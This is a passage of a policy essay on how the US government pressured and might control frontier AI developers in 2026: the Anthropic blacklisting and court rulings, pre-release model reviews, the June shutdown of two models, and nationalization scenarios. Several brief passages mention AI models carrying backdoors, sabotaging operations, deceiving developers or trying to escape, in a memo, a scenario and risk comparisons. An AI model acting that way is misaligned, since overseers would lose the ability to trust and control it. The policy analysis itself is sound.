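By December 2026, the government had forced an AI company to withdraw its models only once, when it used export control law against Anthropic. It had also threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act (DPA) and shut it out of defense contracts. Otherwise, frontier developers had cooperated by agreement, for example by giving the government early access to new models, though they had all seen what happened to Anthropic. None of these steps relied on a declared national emergency.

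### The Pentagon's ultimatum

Anthropic was an established military supplier before the dispute. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce these limits.

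In fall 2025, the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. It thought Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for such weapons, and that Claude might collect more about Americans in surveillance work than the user intended. It also argued that existing law didn't anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

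The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance or in weapons that operate without humans. It objected to a supplier deciding which lawful things the military may do. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to drop the two limits. If it refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the military, the military's partners or any other agency. Or the Pentagon might use the DPA to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits.

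The two threats were hard to reconcile, because one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other implied that it was essential. The DPA threat was also new. Joel Dodge, a lawyer who studies industrial policy, told the Associated Press that the government had never used the act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service.

On February 26, Amodei said publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The Pentagon's chief spokesman repeated the deadline the same day but mentioned only the supply chain threat, so officials seemed to be backing away from the DPA. They may have doubted they would win in court. Hegseth had also just told Anthropic that many other vendors would accept his terms, which would have made it awkward to argue that national defense required Claude.

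### The blacklisting

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Donald Trump posted an order on Truth Social telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave agencies that depended on it, such as the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. In the post, which cited no statute, Trump also wrote that he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency to make them comply" if the company didn't help with the transition.

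About an hour later, Hegseth went further and announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have stopped a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer customer emails.

Agencies complied quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude that day, and State Department staff received instructions to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". On February 28, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude.

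The formal designation, dated March 3, was much narrower than Hegseth's post. It barred Anthropic from supplying products for national security systems, such as those that control weapons or handle intelligence. In court, the Justice Department conceded that military contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. The government relied on two procurement laws, section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Both cover what the government buys, and neither let it stop Anthropic from training Claude or selling it to ordinary customers.

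The Pentagon also kept negotiating. On March 2, Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, wrote a memo calling Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". Two days later he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here." In April, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA reportedly began using it.

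### Two courts, two answers

Because the government had used two statutes, Anthropic filed two cases on March 9, one in a federal district court in California and one in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

Michael's four-page memo contained the government's whole rationale. He argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also complained that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press and wanted a say in operational decisions. Michael later explained that the complaint about operational decisions referred to a meeting in which Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its limits if the Pentagon called to ask.

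Anthropic replied that it couldn't sabotage a model it no longer controlled. Once the Pentagon has a copy of Claude, the company can't access it, alter it or shut it down, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. Anthropic believed the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about the dispute.

In California, Judge Rita Lin first blocked the measures temporarily, then on August 27 ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and it argued mainly that it couldn't trust the company. Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that section 3252 covers sabotage by an adversary, which Anthropic wasn't, and that it didn't allow Hegseth's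 ban on contractors. But she accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier.

The abandoned threat to use the Defense Production Act helped Anthropic win. Judge Lin treated the threat as evidence that officials didn't really believe Anthropic was a saboteur, since Hegseth had proposed treating the company as essential a few days earlier.

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government. On April 8 it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At a hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude and didn't need to use a label that the government typically reserves for companies from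 hostile countries, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

On September 25, the court upheld the designation under the 2018 act by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's responsibility. Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the act's definition of a supply chain risk.

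The majority rejected Anthropic's argument that the act requires malicious intent. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority found it sufficient that Anthropic trained Claude and could in theory supply updates. It also mentioned tasks Claude had refused to do for the government, though Anthropic had since fixed those problems.

This reasoning could apply to far more than one company, because every frontier developer trains its own models and can supply new versions, and most models refuse some requests. If those facts are enough to justify exclusion, the government could probably exclude any developer it has a dispute with.

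Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The government replied on November 18 that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless Anthropic wins in the D.C. Circuit, contractors that rely on Claude for federal work still face legal risk, despite the ruling in California.

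### A voluntary review of new models

While the lawsuits continued, the White House was working on a way to examine new models before their release. OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed in 2024 to let an office in the Commerce Department, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test their models. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, and by then the office had completed more than 40 assessments.

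Mythos made the matter more urgent. Trump planned to sign an order on May 21 that would have asked developers to share their strongest models with the government for up to 90 days before release. He pulled it hours before the ceremony, after phone calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and others. He was reportedly concerned that the order would hold American companies back in competition with China, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). On June 2 he signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, which reduced the maximum from 90 days to 30.

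The order's process starts with classified tests of what a model can do. The director of the NSA uses the results to decide whether the model is a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask for this decision, but the director can also make it without a request.

Under the executive order, the developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners" who get the model before everyone else, so that they can fix their own security flaws first. The order also aims to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get these models, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026).

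The 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, not when the public does. Just Security, a national security law journal, points out that the government and a developer could keep a model within this small group indefinitely.

Trump's order seeks access to companies' AI models as well as information about them, which is more than Joe Biden's 2023 order sought. But participation is voluntary, whereas Biden's reporting rules were mandatory. Trump's order explicitly states that it doesn't authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

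OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the order. Tillipman (2026), in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*, attributes this partly to federal contracts, which all the major developers want. An agency choosing between two AI suppliers can favor the one that took part in the review, and can later make participation a condition of bidding. Similarly, a federal security program for cloud computing began as guidance to agencies and became a practical requirement for selling to them before Congress eventually wrote it into law.

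Days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum that gives defense and intelligence agencies a more direct way to pressure companies. It tells them to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with its AI policies.

### The letter that changed the voluntary system

Ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic received the Commerce Department letter that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. It arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and didn't give details of the security concern. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials feared that foreign military intelligence services would use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

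Anthropic understood that someone had shown the government a way around Fable's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said it had reviewed the technique and found that it exposed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop all new releases.

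Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and officials may have known something they didn't share. But without specific reasons, a company can't easily fix the problem or contest the decision. Anthropic said it wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set by law.

The government relaxed the order in stages. On June 26, Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 and let Anthropic's foreign employees work on it again, according to the law firm Mayer Brown. He withdrew the controls entirely on June 30.

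OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 widely, but it launched the model only to a small group of partners, on the same day that Lutnick relaxed the order. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the change "bad news" and said the government had asked for it. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. Because OpenAI agreed, the government was able to delay a major product by about two weeks without citing any legal authority.

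### Is this a licensing system?

In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was deciding which companies could use the latest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which republished the report. The administration reportedly finished the framework for its reviews in early August but didn't publish it.

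Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls this "de facto licensing". In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that the government now sets the standards a model must meet, chooses who gets it early and decides when the public can have it. Together those amount to a license, although Congress never authorized one. He thinks the June letter showed other developers what might happen if they refused a White House request, so they are now under pressure to comply.

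The Foundation for American Innovation, which isn't a liberal group, shares this complaint. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the order as an involuntary licensing regime in practice, and says the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 confirmed this.

The comparison has two problems. A developer that released a model without a review would not break any law, whereas selling a product without a required license is normally illegal. The June letter is also hard to describe as a punishment for refusing to cooperate, because Anthropic lost access to the market after working with the government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

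That second point might make developers more nervous, because it means cooperating doesn't guarantee a safe release. In some ways they have less protection than they would under a real license, since a license applicant can usually read the standards, expect an answer by a certain date and appeal a refusal. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the framework was still not public, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

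Conner also worries about favoritism. Because the government doesn't have to disclose its trusted partners, it could secretly give a powerful model to one party's national committee before an election and deny it to the other's. He offers no evidence that the government has done this. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict models, with court review.

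"De facto licensing" describes the launch of GPT-5.6 fairly well. It is less clear whether the term still describes the system, because the government doesn't seem to have publicly blocked or delayed another model between July and early December. But export letters to single companies are confidential, and although Anthropic chose to announce the one it received, another company might not.

### The accord and the task force

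The administration's next steps were much gentler. On September 29, two weeks after dismissing fears of AI as a hoax, Trump signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. He called this approach corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

Each company promised to:

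- monitor its models during training and use, including for attempts to hack other systems
- have an internal team check that this monitoring works
- hire an independent outside auditor
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the others

The accord is voluntary, and says only that turning the promises into law may make sense "over time". The auditors report to a committee of the company's board, so the accord falls short of reporting, the mildest of the four degrees of control. A company could find a serious problem and tell its board but not the government without breaking its promise.

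The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could create antitrust problems. Plaintiffs have already sued some developers for allegedly coordinating to slow AI development. A voluntary agreement under the DPA would have offered some protection from such lawsuits.

On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order imposes no obligations on private companies, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), but it started work on a new legal definition that Congress could adopt.

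On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Its leaders include Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Emil Michael, who wrote the memo against Anthropic. They have 120 days, until about February 1, 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The task force can recommend emergency measures, but creating it didn't give the government any new power over AI companies.

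On December 3, task force members met with the companies that had signed the accord. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These deadlines make it easier to check whether the companies are following the accord, but the White House announced no penalty for missing them.

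During the fall, Trump expressed both openness to limits on AI and opposition to strict regulation. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

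These positions are compatible if Trump wants limits that the White House negotiates with companies rather than rules that bind everyone. The accord takes roughly this approach. But his words are a poor guide to what his administration will do about a particular model. In June, it cut off Fable ten days after he signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement.

### What each step rested on

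| Date (2026) | Step | Basis | Effect on the company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 24 | Threat to use the DPA against Anthropic | Standing national defense power, never used | None directly |
| February 27 | Order to stop federal use of Claude | The president's control of federal agencies; Trump cited no statute | Lost government customers |
| March 3 | Supply chain risk designation | Procurement law | Excluded from national security systems |
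| June 2 | Executive Order 14409 | Consent, with pressure from procurement | Early government access to new models |
| June 12 | Letter on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export control law | Shut down both models |
| June 26 | Limited launch of GPT-5.6 | Request from the government | Delayed a wide release |
| September 29 | White House accord | Consent | Promised internal controls and audits |

The administration has mostly used the government's position as a customer. That position is powerful, but a developer that doesn't need federal contracts can refuse. Anthropic did refuse, and it was still free to train and sell its models.

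The June letter got around this limit without an emergency declaration or even a presidential order. It is the closest the government has come to imposing a halt, but it applied to finished models rather than to training. The government has not publicly tried to stop a training run or take possession of a company's weights, so its record in 2026 is little evidence of whether it could do either.

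## Would a president go further, and would it work?

A president will probably take more control over frontier developers than the government had in December 2026, mostly through contracts, shares and conditions on new models. A full takeover seems unlikely without a disaster or a war. A takeover would work better for stopping a dangerous model than for building a better one, because the people who know how to build it could leave.

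### What people have predicted

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of a takeover in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that no startup could handle superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) or protect it from foreign spies. He thought the government wouldn't have to buy the companies, but might work through something like defense contracts and move the leading researchers into a secure facility.

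In early December 2026, the government had no such project, but Aschenbrenner's deadline was still up to two years away. He was right that officials would start to discuss one. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China urged a program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI, as Hastings-Woodhouse notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025). A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* interprets this as early contingency planning, not an immediate plan.

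*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a more gradual process. The US government takes more control of a leading American AI company each time something goes wrong, but the company keeps running the research. After China steals the company's model, the government puts military and intelligence staff on the company's security team. Later, a whistleblower reveals that a newer model may be deceiving its developers, and officials join a committee that oversees the company. In one of the two endings, the president uses the DPA to move computing power from rival companies to the leading one.

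A third view is that the government will stop at *soft nationalization*, meaning growing control over private AI companies without government ownership. Some writers also count minority government shareholdings. On this view, a takeover is a last resort because the developers are too valuable, and too dependent on cloud, chip and energy companies, for the government to absorb easily. Officials can also get most of what they want from smaller measures, such as security rules, limits on customers and seats on boards.

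The Cairo Review expects government control to come in stages. The government would first demand information, then set conditions on training runs and releases, and then draw the companies into classified work with priority access to chips and power. It would consider taking ownership only if these steps failed or a crisis struck.

The summer of 2026 fits this pattern fairly well, since the government went from testing models by agreement to forcing Fable offline. The fall fits it less well, because government control seems to have loosened. The Cairo Review had predicted that the Fable dispute would produce clearer authority and mandatory reporting, but the September accord left the companies to oversee themselves.

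China's government faces fewer legal obstacles to taking over a company than the US government does. The Cairo Review still expects Beijing to prefer steering its AI developers, because a takeover could drive away researchers and slow the work. If it is right, an American president has even more reason to hesitate, because the legal obstacles are greater.

The Atlantic reached a similar conclusion in April 2026, after about a dozen conversations with former officials, AI policy experts and legal scholars. It judged that full seizure was "in all likelihood not going to happen", according to a summary by the website Claw Times. One reason is that the Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and the AI industry is worth trillions of dollars. The article also considered treating AI companies like utilities, so that the government could cap their prices and require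 them to serve every customer.

Samuel Hammond, who works on AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, told The Atlantic that if AI displaced so many workers that a handful of companies ran most of the economy, "some kind of nationalization becomes potentially imperative". That change would be slow and economic, which makes it harder to fit into an emergency statute than an escaped AI model.

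Some of the industry's leaders take the possibility seriously. In March, OpenAI's Sam Altman said he had long thought it might be better if AGI were a government project, but that this didn't seem very likely "on the current trajectory", according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. Alex Karp, who runs the defense software company Palantir, argued that companies invite nationalization if they take white-collar jobs and also refuse to help the military. By June he was saying that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize", as Lichtenberg reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026).

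Karp's company sells to the military and would benefit if AI developers cooperated more with the military, so his warning also serves its interests. But he has a point about politics, because few voters would defend a company they blamed for the loss of their jobs.

### What would change a president's mind

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI called for slower development of the most capable AI. Donald Trump said that a slowdown would only benefit China, according to Cyprus Mail's *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (2026). Most of the predictions assumed nearly the opposite, that a worried government would have to restrain reluctant companies.

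Any president would have an economic reason to hold back. Spending related to AI accounted for about 38 percent of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, according to a Federal Reserve analysis cited by Futurism. An order that frightened AI investors could cause a recession. The president would be blamed for it and would find it hard to prove that the order had prevented any harm.

After a disaster, voters would ask why the president hadn't acted sooner. AI companies are already preparing for such a disaster, according to an October Axios report summarized by the Czech broadcaster ČT24 in *Lídři v oblasti AI čekají na „AIpokalypsu“. Obávají se hněvu veřejnosti*. Their executives expect something like a cyberattack that cuts off banking, internet access or even water, and they think public anger could turn on Trump as well as on them. Many AI experts told Axios they expected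 a major incident within 6 to 12 months.

A president in that position would want to act visibly and fast, and might do too much. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues for preparing options between those extremes, citing the June shutdown of Anthropic's models.

The government could also end up owning an AI company because the company was failing. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose this in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that if taxpayers rescue the industry after a crash, they should own it.

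During the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, the government took shares in General Motors and many banks under a law that Congress had passed for the purpose. A president who would never seize a healthy AI company might well rescue a bankrupt one in the same way. The owners would probably welcome the rescue, and nobody would have to prove that AGI was an emergency.

### Shares instead of orders

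On June 5, 2026, Trump said the government might take shares in AI companies, and that such a partnership with the public "would be a beautiful thing". Senator Bernie Sanders had just proposed a one-time tax that would put half the stock of the largest ones into a public fund, which would have votes and board seats. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected that nationalization would speed up a merger of corporate and government power.

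OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5 percent of its stock (Kalash, 2026, *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*). Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake by early July (PYMNTS, 2026, *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*). Kalash thinks a small public stake could help AI companies by making them look less like they only take from society. It might also persuade a president not to demand more.

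By late 2026 the Trump administration had taken stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The largest is in the chipmaker Intel. The government paid $8.9 billion for 9.9 percent of the company in August 2025, and the shares were worth roughly $41 billion in October 2026, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*.

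Taking a stake in an AI company would appeal to a president mainly because the company agrees to it. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* contrasts this with Harry Truman's seizure of the steel mills, whose owners sued and won. Almost no statute mentions buying shares, but several are broad enough to allow it. A company that has accepted a deal is also unlikely to challenge it in court. The administration could take a minority stake this way without declaring an emergency. A controlling stake would be riskier, because a 1945 law may require Congress to authorize it.

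A company will still agree to give the government shares only if it wants something in return. Joe Biden's administration didn't demand shares when it offered money for new chip factories, partly because most chipmakers would have refused and kept manufacturing in Asia. Intel agreed to give up shares later, when it was in trouble. In return, the government paid promised grants early and released Intel from much of what it had agreed to build. A similar deal with an AI company could also leave the public worse off if officials gave up safety conditions to get the shares.

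A government stake in a frontier developer may also make a halt less likely. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute compares the government to a referee who owns part of a team. If the government held tens of billions of dollars in a developer's stock, stopping that developer's training run would reduce the value of the government's investment. Officials might be tempted to halt a competitor instead.

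Small stakes, especially the non-voting ones that Kalash suggests, give the government money but little say over training. A *golden share*, by contrast, carries no claim on profits but lets the government veto certain decisions.

The government got its first golden share in June 2025, when the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel. The share lets the government appoint one director and veto decisions such as moving the headquarters or closing a plant. Within months, the government used the veto to keep open an Illinois plant where 800 people were about to lose their jobs, according to the Harvard Law Review's *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*.

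A golden share in an AI company could let the government veto decisions to publish a model's weights, move training abroad or start a training run above a certain size. This would amount to a standing power to order a halt, which wouldn't need renewing every year as a national emergency does. The government could also refuse permission until the company passed a safety test.

The government would have difficulty getting a golden share in an AI developer. Nippon Steel accepted one because it needed the government's approval to buy an American company. A developer that isn't selling itself to foreigners needs no such approval, although a large foreign investment might give the government similar leverage. The developer must also consent, and negotiations take time. Two months passed between Trump's order to review the steel deal again and the final agreement. A golden share would therefore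 help in an AI crisis only if the government already had it.

### What a takeover would need

*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* considers what might happen if a president had the legal power to take over a frontier developer and used it. The essay, written under the name jhallard by a former technical employee of one such company, sets the legal questions aside and assumes that a determined government will eventually find a way.

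The **weights** would be the easiest part to take, but jhallard estimates that a captured model would no longer be among the best within about three months. To build the next one, the government would need the training code, the data and a great deal of unwritten knowledge. The government might also dislike how the captured model behaves. In jhallard's example, the model refuses to help with targeting or to sort through intercepted emails, so removing the contract's limits isn't enough.

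**Computing power** is more like the property that governments have seized before. jhallard thinks another developer could put a seized data center to use within weeks, whereas new chips take months or years to arrive. A cloud company may own the data center, so an order to the developer alone might not be enough. But that ownership could also help the government, because a cloud company can cut off a customer and has less to lose by cooperating. Amazon, whose cloud business hosts AI models, reportedly told officials about the weakness in Fable that led to the June shutdown.

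The government could probably provide better **security** than a company can. But if work on the model became classified, everyone doing it would need a security clearance. Many of the leading researchers are foreigners on work visas, so the project would have to make exceptions for them or lose them.

The hardest part would be keeping the staff. jhallard says a handful of people can make the difference between a leading company and an average one. California doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and many of the most important researchers are already worth tens of millions of dollars. Money alone doesn't seem to build a good team. Meta offered enormous pay packages to hire top researchers from its rivals and still hadn't caught up when jhallard wrote.

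The essay imagines a dispute in which the Pentagon forces a developer to remove a model's safeguards. The work takes twice as long as usual because people stop making an effort. Three or four important employees leave within a month, starting with those who work on safety. Investors worry that the government will take more, so the company struggles to pay for computing power it has already ordered. The government guarantees its debts in return for board seats. By then customers are leaving, and the government controls a company that has fallen behind.

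This is a thought experiment, and Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests that developers may be more resilient than it implies. Despite the blacklisting and the June shutdown, the company finished training three new models by October. Outside pressure may have united its employees, though, and they might react differently to a government manager inside the company.

Researchers at these companies sometimes resign on principle. Joe Benton and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in 2026 because they thought AI development was moving too fast to be safe. After a government takeover, people like them might leave if the government wanted to remove safeguards, but stay to help if it wanted to slow development.

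How much the government needs the engineers also depends on its purpose. It would need them to have the best AI in the world, but to lock up a dangerous model it would need only guards and a few experts who understand the system. So jhallard's argument is much stronger against a government AGI project than against a halt.

Employees may also lose their leverage as AI takes over more of the research. jhallard writes that a company that depends on 200 irreplaceable people is hard to coerce, but one with 15 executives and mostly automated research would resemble an ordinary defense contractor. METR's November assessment found that people still directed the research at Anthropic, so this hasn't happened yet. A president who waited a few years might find a takeover easier.

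### Why halting one company isn't enough

A halt would be simpler than a takeover, because the government wouldn't have to run anything. But if it stopped only one developer and the halt lasted, customers and researchers would move to rival companies, and within months a competitor might train a model with the same dangerous abilities.

Halting one developer could still be worthwhile if the danger came from a particular model, such as one trying to escape. The halt would give the developer time to find the problem and warn its rivals. It would do much less about a danger that came from how all the companies train their models.

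The president could order every American developer to stop. In one respect this would be easier than halting a single company, because five of the industry's leaders have asked for a slowdown and no company would fall behind an American rival. They might still object to the terms. The June shutdown showed developers that the government can suspend their main products with little warning, which Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) criticizes. A company that fears such a suspension might share less with officials.

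Foreign developers would carry on during an American halt. Swanson argued in July, in *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, DC at Our A.I. Moment*, that the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 had nearly caught up with America's best. Swanson opposes most AI regulation, but the AI Security Institute's estimate of the American lead in hacking is also short, at four to seven months. If the gap is similar for other abilities, a six-month halt could use up most or all of America's lead.

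The lead might not shrink quite that fast, because Chinese developers that train their models on the answers of American ones would have no new American models to copy. And if the halt prevented a disaster, losing a few months' lead could be worth it.

Keeping American models away from customers has a similar problem. The Cairo Review warns that each government intervention makes open models more attractive, especially Chinese ones, because Washington can't switch them off. A long halt would therefore need China's cooperation, or at least a way to monitor Chinese developers, and no emergency statute can provide either.

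### Would AI be safer under government control?

Arguments for nationalizing AI often begin with who controls it now. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that a weapon of mass destruction shouldn't be in the hands of oligarchs. Voters can't remove the head of OpenAI the way they can remove a president.

That works only if voters and Congress know what the project is doing. A president could hide a secret AGI project from most of Congress, as happened with the Manhattan Project. Outside evaluators such as METR can now publish at least part of what they find inside a company, but they might not be able to publish anything about a classified program.

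Central control could also reduce racing between companies. A company that pauses for more safety tests risks losing customers to one that doesn't, whereas a single project could take the time it needed. But a law that bound all the companies would have the same effect without a takeover. And if the project's purpose was to beat China, the race would continue between governments. The Cairo Review adds that China would then have more reason to pull its own developers closer to the state.

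The strongest safety argument for government ownership is probably security. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the research organization RAND that companies may be unable to protect their model weights from a determined foreign government without their own government's help. But the government could help without owning the companies, by guarding a private data center and vetting its staff, as it does for defense contractors.

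Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare a US government project with three alternatives. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt, and the ratings are their own judgments:

| Approach | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private development, light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
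| US government project | High | Low | High | High |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

"Lock-in" means a bad outcome that nobody can undo, such as a permanent dictatorship. In this comparison, a government project keeps dangerous models away from terrorists but makes war and tyranny more likely. It does nothing about the risk that people lose control of the AI, because Barnett and Scher assume the project would race for global dominance. A government that took over a developer to slow it down would presumably reduce that risk.

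The risk of tyranny is the most serious objection. A president who controlled the only AGI could use it for surveillance, propaganda or cyberattacks, and few outsiders could resist. Today he would need the cooperation of hundreds of engineers, any of whom could refuse or talk to a reporter. Automating their work would make a takeover easier to carry out and easier to abuse.

The Pentagon has tried to make Anthropic drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, so this worry is more than theoretical. The Pentagon's defenders can fairly reply that elected governments, not companies, should decide how the military uses lawful tools. But after a takeover, no company would be left to object, and the dispute might never become public.

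R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that every major technological revolution has produced similar calls for political control. That is a good reason to be suspicious of such calls, but some may still be justified. The government took control of nuclear weapons, and few people now wish it had left them to private companies.

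Good design could reduce some of these dangers. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts with binding authority from Congress to forbid new training runs. The project would set its conditions for pausing in advance, and employees could raise concerns anonymously through a representative. Urgent warnings would go directly to the most senior leaders. The government built a similar system for intelligence in 1959, and within a year it cut the time for critical news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

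A president who took over a company in an emergency would probably have none of this in place. Congress would have to create the board, and experts would need months to agree on when to pause. In the meantime, the president and a few officials would control a model they didn't understand, with help from whichever engineers stayed.

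## Would the courts uphold an emergency order against an AI developer?

Courts would probably let the government demand reports from a frontier developer, but they would probably strike down a takeover. They would probably also strike down a plain order to halt a training run, unless it responded to an attack already under way. But a ruling for the developer could come too late to help, because by then the halt might be over or officials might have copied the weights.

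### Truman and the steel mills

In late 1951, the steel companies and their workers could not agree on a new contract, and the union planned to strike when the existing contract expired on December 31. With the Korean War in its second year, President Harry Truman asked a federal wage board to recommend a settlement, so the union agreed to wait. In March 1952 the union accepted the board's proposal, but the companies rejected it. The union then called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9.

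A few hours before the strike, Truman ordered his secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to manage the mills for the government. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and wrote again 12 days later to say that Congress could reject it, but Congress took no action.

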